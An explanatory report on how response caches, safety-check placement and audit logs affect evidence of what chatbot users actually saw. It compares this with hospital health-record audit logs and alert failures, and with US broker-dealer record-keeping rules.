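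A cache can meet its target and still repeat false answers. According to *Many Steps into One* (2026), vCache limits how often the stored answer disagrees with what the model would write now, not how often it is factually wrong. In that paper's tests, the model was usually wrong, and 62–92% of cache hits returned wrong answers. Removing vCache's safety margin raised the hit rate to about 85% and out-of-date answers to between 100 and 536 per 10,000 queries.

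A company can have a second model check whether a cached answer fits the new question before sending it. Xin and Abouelseoud found that an off-the-shelf model did this badly for search queries, where 21–50% of the matches it approved were labelled as wrong. Training the model on examples from the same service helped. But the model checks for relevance, so a log entry such as "match verified" does not show that the answer passed a safety check.

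### Whose verdict is in the log?

The pharmacy's log might contain "harm: passed" for the vitamin question and nothing for the heart question. API7's gateway behaves this way by default with several moderation tools. The cache runs before them, so a hit returns before they check the request or the reply, and API7 acknowledges that the current request gets no new decision from those tools.

An update can change whether a safety check runs before or after the cache lookup. In version 3.10.2 of API7's gateway, the tool that uses Amazon's moderation service checked requests before the lookup. Version 3.10.3, released in July 2026, moved that check after the lookup. A cache hit in June could therefore have its own verdict on the question, while a hit in August, with the same settings, had none. An investigator who didn't know about the update might think the August log was incomplete.

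The original verdict may be missing too. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* explains that if a deployer has set a harm category to "flag" and the classifier doesn't respond, the request goes ahead without a check. If the cache then stored that reply, every later hit would return text that no classifier had checked.

The rules can also change while a reply is in the cache. Suppose the pharmacy decides on Tuesday morning to block all advice about stopping medicines. A reply stored on Monday passed under the old policy, and the cache may still send it on Tuesday afternoon. Cloudflare's list of inputs to an exact cache's hash includes the model but not the version of the safety policy or classifier, and Cloudflare warns that it may update the classifier. A policy change doesn't affect stored replies unless the gateway rechecks each hit or the deployer empties the cache.

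A new safety instruction in the system prompt may not affect cached replies. Microsoft recommends that its semantic cache ignore system messages when comparing requests. This makes sense for finding similar questions, but the cache can then answer a request sent under today's instructions with a reply written under last month's, if that reply is still stored. Microsoft warns in its documentation for storing replies that semantic caching can return answers that are "incorrect, outdated, or unsafe for the current request".

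Companies sometimes cache verdicts as well as replies. NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache* describes guardrail software that reuses a safety model's earlier result when the same prompt recurs. A new log entry can therefore read "passed" even though no classifier ran at that time. Cisco's AI security software stores each cached verdict with a marker for the cache's current generation, and looks it up by the judging model and the text, among other details. A deployer could use similar details to tell old verdicts from new ones.

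### Will the stored answer still exist?

By the time someone complains, the cache may have deleted the reply.

| Cache | How long it keeps a reply |
|---|---|
| API7, exact | 1 hour by default |
| API7, semantic | 24 hours by default |
| Cloudflare, exact | From 60 seconds to one month, as the deployer chooses |
| Cloudflare, similarity | 48 hours by default |
| Microsoft, semantic | 60 seconds in its sample configuration |

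Two weeks later, someone who asked about the heart tablets would find the entry gone from all of these except a Cloudflare exact cache with a long lifetime. Once the entry is gone, a log that holds only its identifier or hash can't be used to retrieve it.

Cloudflare's similarity cache clears an answer early if the document passages behind it change or disappear. This keeps answers up to date, but when a company corrects a mistake in its documents, it may also delete the evidence of what users saw.

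It can be hard to tell how old an answer is, even while it is still in the cache. When API7's semantic cache finds a match, it can copy the stored answer into the exact cache. If the copy gets a new one-hour lifetime, an answer could last almost 25 hours at the default settings. An investigator would need to know whether the logged age counts from the original answer or from the copy.

### What went wrong at ChatGPT in March 2023?

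A cache can also return another user's data. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in someone else's history. The fault was in software that connected OpenAI's servers to Redis, which the company used to cache user information rather than replies to similar questions.

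The servers reused a shared pool of connections to the cache. Suppose a server sent Ana's request and cancelled it before collecting the answer, leaving her data in the connection. When Ben's request used the same connection, the server would collect Ana's data and treat it as Ben's. Usually the data was the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes the type matched and the result looked valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI made a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

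OpenAI estimated that the fault might have exposed payment-related details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Someone could see the details only if a subscriber opened a misdirected email or visited a particular account page. OpenAI believed that extremely few people had their data seen by someone else, but it did not publish a count.

OpenAI had to combine several sources of data to identify affected users. Afterwards it added checks that cached data belonged to the user requesting it, and improved its logging to detect the fault. A safety verdict would not have revealed the problem, because another person's chat title can be harmless text.

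Caches can also be designed to share replies between users. API7's gateway doesn't separate stored replies by user unless the deployer turns that on. Sharing is reasonable for a reply about opening hours, but risky if the reply contains a customer's name or prescription. An investigator therefore needs to know whose request created the stored reply.

### What should the log record for each hit?

Gateways already report some cache details to the software that calls them. Cloudflare reports whether a reply came from the cache. API7 also reports the cached reply's age and, for semantic matches, the similarity score. Kong's *AI Semantic Cache Policy* lists the cache entry's key, age and remaining lifetime. None of the three includes the original safety verdict or the policy behind it, so the deployer would have to add them.

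For the heart tablets, a useful entry might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time of hit | 3 June, 14:10 |
| Cache entry | 5821, created 2 June, 16:00, for another customer |
| Original question | "Can I stop taking my vitamin tablets today?" |
| New question | "Can I stop taking my heart tablets today?" |
| Match | 0.96, threshold 0.95, higher is closer |
| Original check | Harm: passed, 2 June, 16:00 |
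| Policy and classifier version then | 14 |
| Policy and classifier version now | 15 |
| New check on this hit | None |

The pharmacy would also need to keep the reply's exact wording after the cache deletes it, with an identifier linking that wording to this entry. One saved copy is enough for an answer that thousands of people received.

The two version numbers are useful even before anyone complains. If the pharmacy discovers that version 14 let dangerous advice through, it can search for cache hits where the original check used version 14 and there was no new check. This would find the customer with the heart tablets, even though the model never generated a reply for her.

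## What have clinical record systems learned about proving what a clinician saw?

Hospitals had to work out what someone saw on a screen long before chatbots existed. If a doctor prescribes a drug that harms a patient, investigators may need to know whether the screen showed the patient's allergy or a warning. Most US hospitals keep charts in an electronic health record (EHR), software that stores notes, test results, medicines and orders. The EHR also keeps an audit log of what people do in it. According to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*, the log tracks the viewer, the action, the time and the patient's record.

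An entry in this log is good evidence that somebody opened a chart but weak evidence of what the screen displayed. In an invented case, Dr Osei opens a patient's medication list at 9:14, when it includes 5 mg of a blood thinner. At 11:00 a pharmacist lowers the dose to 3 mg. Weeks later, an investigator asks what Dr Osei saw.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Audit log entry | Dr Osei opened the medication list at 9:14. |
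| The list as it is now | The dose is 3 mg. |
| A dated history of changes | The stored dose at 9:14 was 5 mg. |
| An image of the screen at 9:14 | The dose on display, if it was in view |

The stored dose can also differ from the dose on display. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told Congress about a new EHR in which updates to a patient's active medication list did not routinely appear at the next appointment (VA OIG, 2024). With this fault, the change history could contain the new dose while the doctor saw the old one.

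### What do US rules require?

Two sets of US rules cover different parts of this problem. The first is the health privacy law HIPAA. Its audit rule, 45 CFR 164.312(b) (eCFR, *Technical safeguards*), requires most health care providers and insurers, and the contractors who handle their data, to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic patient information. The rule doesn't list which events to record or mention what a screen displayed. The health department's explanation, HHS (2017), likewise describes the main purpose of an audit trail as recording system activity.

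The second set, 21 CFR Part 11, comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and covers electronic records in areas such as drug manufacturing and clinical trials, not ordinary hospital charts. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires organisations to keep secure, computer-generated audit trails with the date and time of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record, and says changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information". Organisations must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record itself and be able to produce complete copies that people can read.

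Suppose a nurse in a drug trial enters a dose as 50 mg and later corrects it to 5 mg. A log entry that reads "dose changed, 14:02" records the change but not the original value. Gabriel Buta, writing for a pharmaceutical engineering society, criticises companies that log who changed what, add a timestamp and assume they have met the audit trail requirement. The FDA says it interprets Part 11 narrowly and uses discretion in enforcing that requirement, so companies may not always be held to it fully.

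The HIPAA rule is broad enough to cover viewing a chart, but its audit provision doesn't require anyone to keep the chart's earlier contents. Part 11 protects earlier contents, but viewing isn't among the actions it lists. An organisation that logged views and kept earlier contents could establish who opened a record and what the record contained at that moment. It still wouldn't have a record of what the screen showed, because a readable copy can have a different layout and neither text requires a copy of the display.

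The FDA's rule against obscuring earlier entries would be useful for chatbots. If a company retracts a reply and overwrites its stored copy with "Sorry, I can't help with that", nobody can recover the original. Under the rule, the company would add the stock message as a new entry and leave the original in place.

### Can an audit log show that a doctor read something?

Researchers have tried to use audit logs for more than the rules require. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019) traced 799 alerts that a Massachusetts medical group had sent to the electronic inboxes of 75 primary care doctors and other clinicians. Each alert concerned the medicines of an older patient who had just left hospital. An earlier trial had found that the alerts neither increased follow-up visits nor reduced returns to hospital, and the researchers wanted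 to know what the clinicians had done with the alerts.

The logs showed that the intended doctor was the first to open 627 of the 799 alerts, and a colleague or covering doctor opened the other 172. A log that recorded only "opened" would therefore have been misleading for more than a fifth of the alerts. The researchers could follow the doctor's next steps for 616 alerts. In 208 of these cases, the doctor went straight to the patient's record. In the 408 cases where the doctor did not, the alert stayed on display for a median of 15 seconds. By the end of the day after opening, doctors had done something in the patient's record for 538 of the 799 alerts.

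The researchers used display time to estimate viewing time. But when a short alert is on screen for fifteen seconds, the doctor could have read it or only glanced at it while answering the phone, and the log doesn't show which. An action in the chart is somewhat better evidence that the doctor read the alert, though they might have opened the chart for another reason.

The researchers also wanted to know how full each inbox was when an alert arrived, but the logs did not record this, and the EHR kept no past versions of changing lists such as inboxes and medication lists. To rebuild an inbox, the team collected every message the doctor had received in the previous year and removed those the doctor had completed or postponed before the alert arrived. This worked for counting messages because the system had kept each message and its status. If it had deleted the messages, the team could not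 have rebuilt the inbox from a log of what the doctor opened.

Many of the log codes had no clear documentation, so the team created simulated patients and triggered alerts for them to find the right entries. A doctor opened the alerts and clicked through the charts while a data manager looked up which entries appeared. This is a sound way to learn what a log entry means, and a chatbot company could use it to check whether a "filtered" log entry matches what a test user sees.

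*Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies based on EHR logs and found that only eight reported validating their measures. Only one of the eight compared logged time with a screen recording. Of the 58 studies that measured how long people actively used the EHR, 34 explained how they defined active use or cited a description.

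The definition greatly affects how much time is counted. Suppose a doctor opens a note, reads it for three minutes without touching the mouse or keyboard, and closes it. A method from Epic, a large EHR company, stops counting when clicks or keystrokes are five seconds or more apart, so it would treat the three minutes as inactive. A researcher who allowed pauses of up to five minutes would count all of them. Both methods would give the same results if the doctor had gone to get coffee instead of reading the note. Seventeen studies in the review warned that their measures might undercount EHR use, for example because people can read without clicking.

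Anyone who tried to infer from a chatbot's log whether someone read an answer would face the same difficulty. People may scroll occasionally while reading a long answer, but reading a short one requires no action.

### How did safety alerts stop without anyone noticing?

Many EHRs contain decision-support rules, which check a patient's data and show the clinician an alert when something needs attention. An alert "fires" when a rule produces it. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four rules that had gone wrong at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

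One rule reminded doctors to test the thyroid of patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug, for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still checked for 40. Alerts continued for patients already on the drug, whose records kept the old code, but never appeared for patients who started it later. The number of alerts fell so gradually that nobody noticed until February 2013, when Wright was demonstrating the system and the alert failed to appear for test patients.

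The researchers estimated how many alerts were missing by fitting a straight-line trend, adjusted for weekends, to the days when the rule worked. The trend predicted 33,293 alerts during the faulty period, but the log contained 23,519, so about 9,774 were missing. The number of patients affected was probably smaller because the same alert can fire several times for one person.

The log had no entry for any of those patients, but it would also have had none if they hadn't needed a test. Chatbot logs have the same weakness, since a missing flag doesn't show that a classifier ran.

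Wright and colleagues then graphed all 201 active alerts and found that one, which recommended lead tests for two-year-olds, had stopped completely. It failed to fire an estimated 176,708 times over 850 days, and finding the cause required three kinds of record.

| Record | What the researchers learned |
|---|---|
| Change log that staff kept by hand | Nothing, since its last entry for this rule was from 2006 |
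| Automatic audit log of rule changes | Someone had changed the rule, but a software fault hid the order and dates of the changes. |
| Backup tapes of the system | The rule had two extra conditions, on sex and smoking, with no values filled in. |

The empty conditions could never be true, so the rule never fired. The tapes solved the problem because they held the rule itself, while both logs held only information about changes to it. Nobody could establish why the conditions were there, but the researchers suspected that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule.

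Users noticed faults much faster when the faults caused extra alerts. After a software upgrade, the hospital's system produced about 1.24 million alerts instead of the roughly 381,000 expected from the trend, and users complained at once. One healthy two-month-old boy's record filled with reminders for mammograms and cholesterol tests.

These problems also occurred outside Boston. Of 29 chief medical information officers who answered a survey, 27 said their organisations had experienced at least one such malfunction, and none was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later collected 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites with various EHRs. In 33 cases an alert fired when it should not have, in 18 an alert failed to fire when it should have,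 and another three malfunctions slowed the system down. Because people mostly volunteered the cases, the figures can't show how common each fault is. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) added nine more, including both false and missing alerts.

In the remaining 14 of the 68 cases, which are the most relevant to displayed text, the alert fired at the right time but showed the wrong words or offered the wrong action. For example, a rule suggested adding sickle cell disease to a patient's problem list. A doctor who disagreed should have been able to choose "Patient does not have problem", but the screen offered "Patient does not have gestational diabetes". A count of firings would look normal during such a fault, so finding it requires checking the wording.

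Counts are still useful for detecting other faults. At one hospital, an outside service that judged whether scans were appropriate stopped returning results for four days. Nobody complained, but automated monitoring detected that the alert had dropped from firing more than 1,000 times a day to not firing at all. A chatbot company that stored only safety verdicts could use counts to detect a classifier that had stopped working. Users are unlikely to notice, since someone who should have seen a helpline number has no reason to know it was missing.

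### Triggered, displayed, read and overridden

A hospital's statement that "the doctor got the alert" can refer to several events, each with its own counterpart in a chatbot.

| Event | In a clinic | In a chatbot | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | A rule finds that a patient meets its conditions. | A safety system flags a message or reply. | The alert log or the safety verdict |
| Displayed | The alert appears on the doctor's screen. | A warning or reply appears on the user's screen. | A record from the screen or the client |
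| Read | The doctor takes in the words. | The user takes in the words. | A response that depends on the wording |
| Overridden | The doctor dismisses the alert or rejects its advice. | The user dismisses a warning or asks again. | The click or message, with the wording it answered |

In the Massachusetts study, 190 of the 799 inbox alerts stayed unopened for more than 48 hours. Pop-up alerts, which interrupt the doctor's work, shorten the delay but don't guarantee that the doctor reads them.

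Doctors who override an alert may have read it and rightly rejected it, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they ignored it. *Impact of an Electronic Health Record–Based Interruptive Alert Among Patients With Headaches* reports a trial of an alert that offered help with diagnosis and treatment. Of 2,677 firings, doctors overrode or dismissed 2,228 (83%), ignored 146 and acted on 303. Researchers checked the records of 1,355 patients and found that 626 had no confirmed headache disorder of the relevant kind or were already seeing a neurologist, so many of the doctors may have been right to reject the alert.

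The reasons doctors give for overriding an alert can help show whether they read it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about blood pressure in kidney patients. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, most often choosing reasons such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", which the study treats as a sign that they had read and understood the advice. That is plausible, but a hurried doctor can pick a sensible reason from a menu without reading much of the alert.

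Accepting an alert was no more conclusive. Doctors went on to sign only about a third of the orders they placed from an alert that had already ticked the order for them. One patient later noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on a visit summary and wrote that they had never taken it, although a log would have shown an alert, an order and the drug on their medication list. The doctor replied that there might have been a misunderstanding and removed it from the list.

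Chatbots have an advantage here because users write in their own words. If a chatbot displays a helpline number and the user writes "I rang them and nobody answered", that message is better evidence that the user read the number than any menu choice. But it is only useful if the company has kept the chatbot's reply containing the number.

### Thousands of orders that never arrived

In the alert cases, clinicians often missed something the screen should have shown. The VA's new EHR instead showed clinicians that an order had succeeded when it had not. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022) describes what happened after the system, made by Cerner (now part of Oracle), went live at a medical centre in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020.

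To order a scan or an appointment, a clinician had to choose a location from a list, which included some that the software had not matched to that type of order. If the clinician chose one of these, the system accepted the order as successful but sent it to the "unknown queue", which staff could not see. One VA leader compared this to a post office hiding undeliverable mail behind a bush.

By June 2021, the system had failed to deliver 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 others. The first clue came from patients, who asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported the problem four days after the launch, and the next day Cerner's staff found more than 2,000 lost orders.

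VA reviewers assessed 1,286 events and classified 149 as harm to patients: two major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a clinician ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless man at risk of suicide. The order went to the queue, so nobody scheduled his care. He later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand, and a hospital admitted him. VA OIG did not independently verify the VA's data. VA leaders objected that the radiology orders should not count as unfilled, but the inspectors kept them in the total because staff had to deal with each one.

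An exact recording of the clinician's screen would have been valuable here, but it would have shown a successful order, not the fault. An investigator would also have needed the queue and the receiving department's list, and the simplest test would have been to compare the number of orders sent with the number received. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to compare the replies a server sent with the replies clients reported displaying. A server log marked "delivered" can be as misleading as the clinician's success message if the client sends no confirmation.

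What the screen showed mattered in deciding who was to blame. The VA's deputy secretary wrote that orders went unfulfilled mainly because of human error, such as data entry mistakes. The inspectors rejected this because the software had offered the invalid locations, let clinicians sign the orders and given them false feedback. The VA's older system would have warned the clinician and refused the signature. Someone who had only the stored order, with its wrong location, could easily have blamed the clinician.

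Cerner asserted in its documents that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, and cited an email as proof. When the inspectors asked for the email, the VA office in charge of the project could not produce it, and the leader said they had not known about the queue before the launch. The inspectors had a reference to the email but not its text, which made the approval hard to verify.

Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning in February 2022, but some orders still failed to reach their destinations. On 23 June 2022, the project's director told inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 in it that morning. VA OIG recommended that the VA evaluate the technology and the fixes, and review why Cerner had failed to disclose the queue. According to VA OIG, the VA completed the evaluation but never carried out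 the review.

### Where does the comparison with chatbots break down?

A hospital can often manage without a picture of the screen because most of what a clinician sees comes from a chart the hospital already keeps. US providers are generally required by law to keep that chart for years, and HIPAA requires them to protect it from improper alteration or destruction. If Dr Osei's hospital has the dated history of the medication list, an investigator can use the audit log entry for 9:14 to look up the dose listed at that time. A chatbot's reply has no such source. The model generates it once, and if the company doesn't save it, an investigator can't recover it from the time of the conversation.

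Alerts are the part of an EHR most like a chatbot, because the software creates them at the moment of use from rules that change. Hospitals have also had the most trouble proving what happened with alerts, as the broken lead-testing rule showed.

Hospitals also usually decide which version of the EHR runs on their workstations, so they can set up a simulated patient and repeat a doctor's clicks. A chatbot company can test its own app in the same way, but it may not know which device and settings a user had at a given time.

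Clinicians use the same software every day, have training in it, and know whom to call when something goes wrong. End users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions that Wright and colleagues collected. HIPAA also requires a unique name or number for each user, so a hospital can usually find the person and ask what they saw. But someone who consults a chatbot once, perhaps without an account, has little idea of what a normal answer looks like, and the company may have no way to reach them.

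The most awkward difference between hospital and chatbot logs is whose activity they record. A hospital's audit log tracks employees to protect patients, and staff can expect their employer to check which charts they open. A chatbot log that recorded every displayed sentence, scroll and pause would track the customer, who might be asking about an abortion or a debt. Hospitals offer no ready answer to that problem because the employee whose screen is logged is usually not the patient whose private information is on it.

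## What do financial rules require firms to keep of what customers received?

US broker-dealers, firms that trade investments for customers or for themselves, must keep a copy of every business message they send customers, as well as the messages customers send them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sets this requirement. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that supervises these firms, publishes the text of the rule in *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025).

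Rule 17a-4 requires firms to keep the originals of messages they receive and "copies of all communications sent (and any approvals thereof)". If a supervisor approves a letter about a fund and the firm keeps only the entry "approved, 4 May", the firm has broken the rule because it didn't keep the letter. A chatbot log that contains only safety verdicts is likewise missing the messages. The rule doesn't define "approval", so it is unclear whether an automatic verdict such as "passed" would count as one.

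Firms must keep these messages for at least three years, and keep them easily accessible for the first two. A firm that sent a reply on 3 June 2026 would have to keep it until at least 3 June 2029, long after most response caches would have deleted it. Firms must keep the daily record of trades for six years, and records of an account's terms for six years after the account closes.

The rule also covers some of the context an investigator would need. Firms must keep their compliance manuals, and every update to them, until three years after they stop using them, so an investigator can look up the policy in force when a message went out. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be dated copies of the guardrail's settings. A firm that runs an internal trading system must also keep notices it gives to all of the system's customers or to a whole class of them, including automated notices about malfunctions.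 These notices are similar to a chatbot's stock messages.

### When can a firm recreate a record instead of keeping it?

Firms produce reports to look for unusual activity in customer accounts. For this kind of record, the rule lets them either keep each report for 18 months or produce it again when a regulator asks. Producing a report again is similar to replaying a chatbot's prompt.

If a firm has changed its system in the past 18 months and can't reproduce a report in its original format, the rule lets it run the old data through the new system and explain each change that affected the result. If it can't reproduce the report at all, the firm must hand over the parameters it used and say how often it ran the report.

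This works because the firm calculates these reports from data it still has. The paragraph on messages to customers includes no such alternative, so the firm has to keep copies of the messages. Similarly, a chatbot company can recalculate a safety verdict from a saved reply if it still has the right version of its classifier, but it can't reconstruct the reply from the verdict.

### Unalterable storage or an audit trail

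Keeping a copy is of little use if someone can change it without anyone noticing. When the SEC first set conditions for electronic storage in 1997, it required a format called "write once, read many", or WORM, which prevents records from being overwritten or erased. At the time, most firms that stored records electronically used optical disks such as CD-ROMs. The SEC later accepted software that prevents changes, so firms no longer needed special disks.

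The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gave broker-dealers a second option. Since May 2023, they have been able to keep records in a system that allows changes, provided that it maintains a complete audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each, the identity of any individual responsible, and enough information to re-create the original record.

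To illustrate how the options differ, suppose a customer asks a brokerage's chatbot what it costs to sell a fund, and the reply goes through three versions.

| Version | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Selling is free." | The model |
| 2 | "Selling costs $10." | An automatic correction |
| 3 | "Selling costs $10, plus 1% in the first year." | An employee's correction |

A customer who sells $20,000 of the fund in the first year would pay a $210 charge under version 3, but version 1 said there would be no charge. What the firm must keep depends on when it made the edits.

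| When the edits happened | Unalterable storage | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| Before the firm sent the reply, so the customer received only version 3 | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| After the firm sent version 1, and only in the firm's stored copy | Version 1, which the edits cannot overwrite | Version 3, a log of both edits, and the means to re-create version 1 |
| Between messages, so the customer received all three versions | Three separate messages | Three separate messages, each with its own trail |

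Both options matter most in the second row. An ordinary database that stored only the latest text would contain version 3, and the firm might conclude that the customer had ignored a clear warning about the fee. Under either option, the firm could still produce the text "Selling is free."

The entry for version 2 in that row is less certain. The audit trail must record that someone or something changed the text, but the firm probably doesn't have to be able to re-create a version that no customer received. The SEC had proposed that firms be able to re-create "interim iterations" as well as the original, but removed those words from the final rule.

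The SEC used the daily record of trades as an example to explain this change. A firm's system may update the underlying information all day, but the rule requires only the finished record for the day, and the audit trail applies to that record. Drafts don't need an audit trail unless another rule requires the firm to keep them.

If the same reasoning applies to chatbots, the delivered text is the finished record and the generated text is a draft. In the first row, a firm that followed the rule could show an investigator what it sent the customer, but might be unable to show that the model had mistakenly written "Selling is free" or that two corrections had been necessary. A firm that logged only the model's output could show the mistake but not what the customer received.

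The rule also treats automatic edits differently from human ones. National Regulatory Services, a compliance consultancy, told the SEC that an automated process often makes the change, so there may be no person to name. The final rule therefore requires firms to record the time of every change and, if a person made it, that person's identity. For the fund reply, the trail would identify the employee who wrote version 3. It would not have to name the program that produced version 2 unless that is needed to establish that the record is authentic, although an investigator would want to know which program it was.

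### Firms' objections to the cost

Firms had complained about WORM storage for years. LPL Financial, a large brokerage, told the SEC that its WORM system was expensive to build and maintain and served only to comply with the rule. American Funds Distributors said it copied records from the systems its staff used every day into one that was harder to use. Fidelity said WORM records were hard to search, so examiners usually asked for extracts from the ordinary systems.

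The SEC largely accepted these complaints. It confirmed that its staff typically asked for the WORM copy only when they suspected that someone had altered a record. That possibility is a good reason to have protected copies, because an ordinary system is adequate only until someone has a motive to change its records. The audit trail was meant to give firms the same protection in the systems they already used.

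Some firms and trade groups asked the SEC to adopt the looser standard of the US derivatives regulator, which requires "appropriate systems and controls" to keep records authentic and reliable. The Financial Services Institute, one of the groups, argued that the audit-trail requirement dictated particular technology and would make it harder to adopt new methods. The SEC replied that it was prescribing a result and that firms could choose how to achieve it. The audit-trail requirement is easier to test than "appropriate" controls would be, because an examiner can ask for the original of an altered record and see whether the firm produces it.

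The SEC's argument is stronger, at least for records that may become evidence. Its test would also be easy to apply to a chatbot. An auditor could pick a reply that the company had retracted and ask for the original text.

Firms also worried about having to keep too much. SIFMA, a securities industry association, said it might not always be possible to reproduce every version of a record that had changed several times. American Funds Distributors suggested keeping a log of changes instead. In response, the SEC limited the audit trail to finished records, which reduces the burden but leaves out drafts.

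The text takes up little space. A service that sent a million replies a day, at 1.5 kilobytes each, would accumulate about 1.6 terabytes in three years, before backups. Most of the expense is in running, searching and securing the systems. The SEC's compromise also does not protect customers' privacy. The firm has to keep what customers write to it about its business, and a message about selling a fund may mention a divorce or an illness.

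### How do FINRA's rules apply to chatbots?

FINRA's *Communications with the Public* divides firms' written messages to investors into correspondence, retail communications and institutional communications. A chatbot's messages can fall into any of the three, depending on their nature and how many people receive them, according to guidance quoted in InvestmentNews' *Finra clarifies guidelines around AI, chatbot communications* (2024).

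According to Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*, a message that reaches 25 or fewer retail investors in any 30-day period is correspondence, and one that reaches more is a retail communication. A single conversation between an investor and a chatbot would probably count as correspondence.

A response cache makes the 25-investor limit for correspondence harder to apply. If a brokerage stores the answer "Selling costs $10" and sends it to 25 retail investors in June, it counts as correspondence. If a 26th retail investor receives it in the same 30 days, the same text becomes a retail communication. A firm that doesn't record its cache hits can't tell when this happens.

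Firms have record-keeping duties for both categories. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) includes chat messages, texts and interactive blogs among the business communications these duties cover. The report also restates the requirement that firms have a system of supervision suited to their business. If they use generative AI for that supervision, their policies may address the model's accuracy and reliability. A brokerage that used a language model to check its chatbot's replies would have reason to consider both the checking model and the chatbot.

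FINRA suggests that firms monitoring generative AI may want to store logs of prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that this is significantly more specific than the previous year's advice. Although this is still a suggestion, a firm that decided against output logs would need another way to keep its chatbot's replies, because a reply about the firm's business is a communication it has sent.

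In its suggestion, FINRA doesn't specify which text counts as "output". For the fund reply, an output log could contain "Selling is free." if the firm recorded the model's text, or version 3 if it recorded the text after both corrections. Only version 3 would be a copy of what the firm sent. FINRA's suggestion also doesn't mention keeping the safety verdict or the text on the customer's screen.

FINRA based its advice on firms that used generative AI mostly for internal work, above all for summarising documents and extracting information. But the share of member firms that reported using generative AI doubled in a year to a quarter, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), which covers the next edition of the oversight report, published on 7 December 2026.

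The new edition warns that "limited auditability" may worsen the risks of AI agents, and it suggests keeping detailed activity logs. These would help an investigator follow what an agent did, but the firm would still need a copy of any message the agent sent to a customer.

### Missing messages and fines

Financial regulators can punish a firm for a missing record without having to show that the missing message misled a customer. The SEC notes that a firm breaks the rule if it can't produce a required record because someone overwrote or lost it.

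Most of the gaps FINRA describes have ordinary causes. Some firms failed to keep business texts, or non-email messages that staff sent through approved channels. At other firms, employees contacted customers through personal email or other "off-channel" services that the firm didn't monitor. Global Relay's *FINRA 2026 Oversight Report flags GenAI, recordkeeping, and cybersecurity risks* says FINRA imposed considerable fines on multiple firms and individuals over missing records, many in cases involving off-channel messages. The article gives no total for the fines, and Global Relay has an interest in emphasising the risk because it sells message-archiving software.

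The fines give firms a reason to keep messages before anyone complains. They don't show that a firm with a complete archive treats its customers better, or that its archive matches what customers saw.

To find gaps, FINRA suggests that firms look for a fall in activity on an approved channel, because staff may have moved their conversations elsewhere. The same method revealed a broken hospital alert when its daily count dropped to zero. A chatbot company could use it too, by comparing the number of replies its server sent each day with the number in its archive.

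FINRA also recommends testing outside record-keeping companies by pretending to be a regulator and asking them for records. A deployer could run a similar test with little effort by choosing a few of last month's conversations and asking its supplier for the exact replies. If the supplier returned only token counts and verdicts, the deployer would have time to fix the problem before an incident made the text important.

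Under Rule 17a-4, a brokerage remains responsible for its records even if another company prepares or stores them. If the records are on an outside company's servers, that company must normally promise the SEC in writing to let examiners inspect them and to hand over copies. A cloud company can make a more limited promise not to obstruct access if the brokerage can reach its records without the cloud company's help.

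Many chatbots have no such arrangement. When a deployer builds a chatbot on a cloud platform and adds its own step to rewrite replies, each company may assume that the other has kept the reply. The brokerage rule avoids this problem by making one company responsible for the record, even if another company stores it.

### What if the customer also has a copy?

European Union consumer law requires businesses, for some contracts, to give the customer certain information on a "durable medium", such as paper or email. The customer must be able to store the information, consult it for as long as they are likely to need it, and reproduce it unchanged.

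A reply that exists only in a chat window fits this description badly if the company can later edit or delete it. An emailed transcript fits much better. It also gives an investigator a copy that the company can't alter after a dispute begins, which can be compared with the company's own. The publishers who challenged Google's AI summaries in Munich relied on similar copies that they had to save themselves.

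A transcript has limits too, since one prepared from the final version of the conversation would leave out any retracted text.

### Does a copy of the message prove what the customer saw?

The brokerage rule covers messages that a firm sends, so at best it preserves the delivered text, which may differ from what the customer saw. Suppose the server sends version 3 of the fund reply, but a fault in the phone app cuts the text off at the comma. The customer sees "Selling costs $10" and sells, then finds a further charge of $200. The firm's archive would contain the full, unaltered sentence, even though the customer would be right to say that only part of it appeared.

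The rule requires a firm's system to verify automatically that it stores records completely and accurately. The SEC intended this as a check that the system captures the whole of each original record. The check covers a message's path into the archive but not its path from the server to the customer's screen.

Unalterable storage can also preserve the wrong text. If the brokerage connected its archive to the model instead of to the final stage before sending, the archive would store "Selling is free." as the reply, although the customer had received version 3. Nobody could overwrite the stored text for three years, and an examiner might trust it more for that reason. Before relying on the archive, the examiner would need to know where in the system the firm copied the text.

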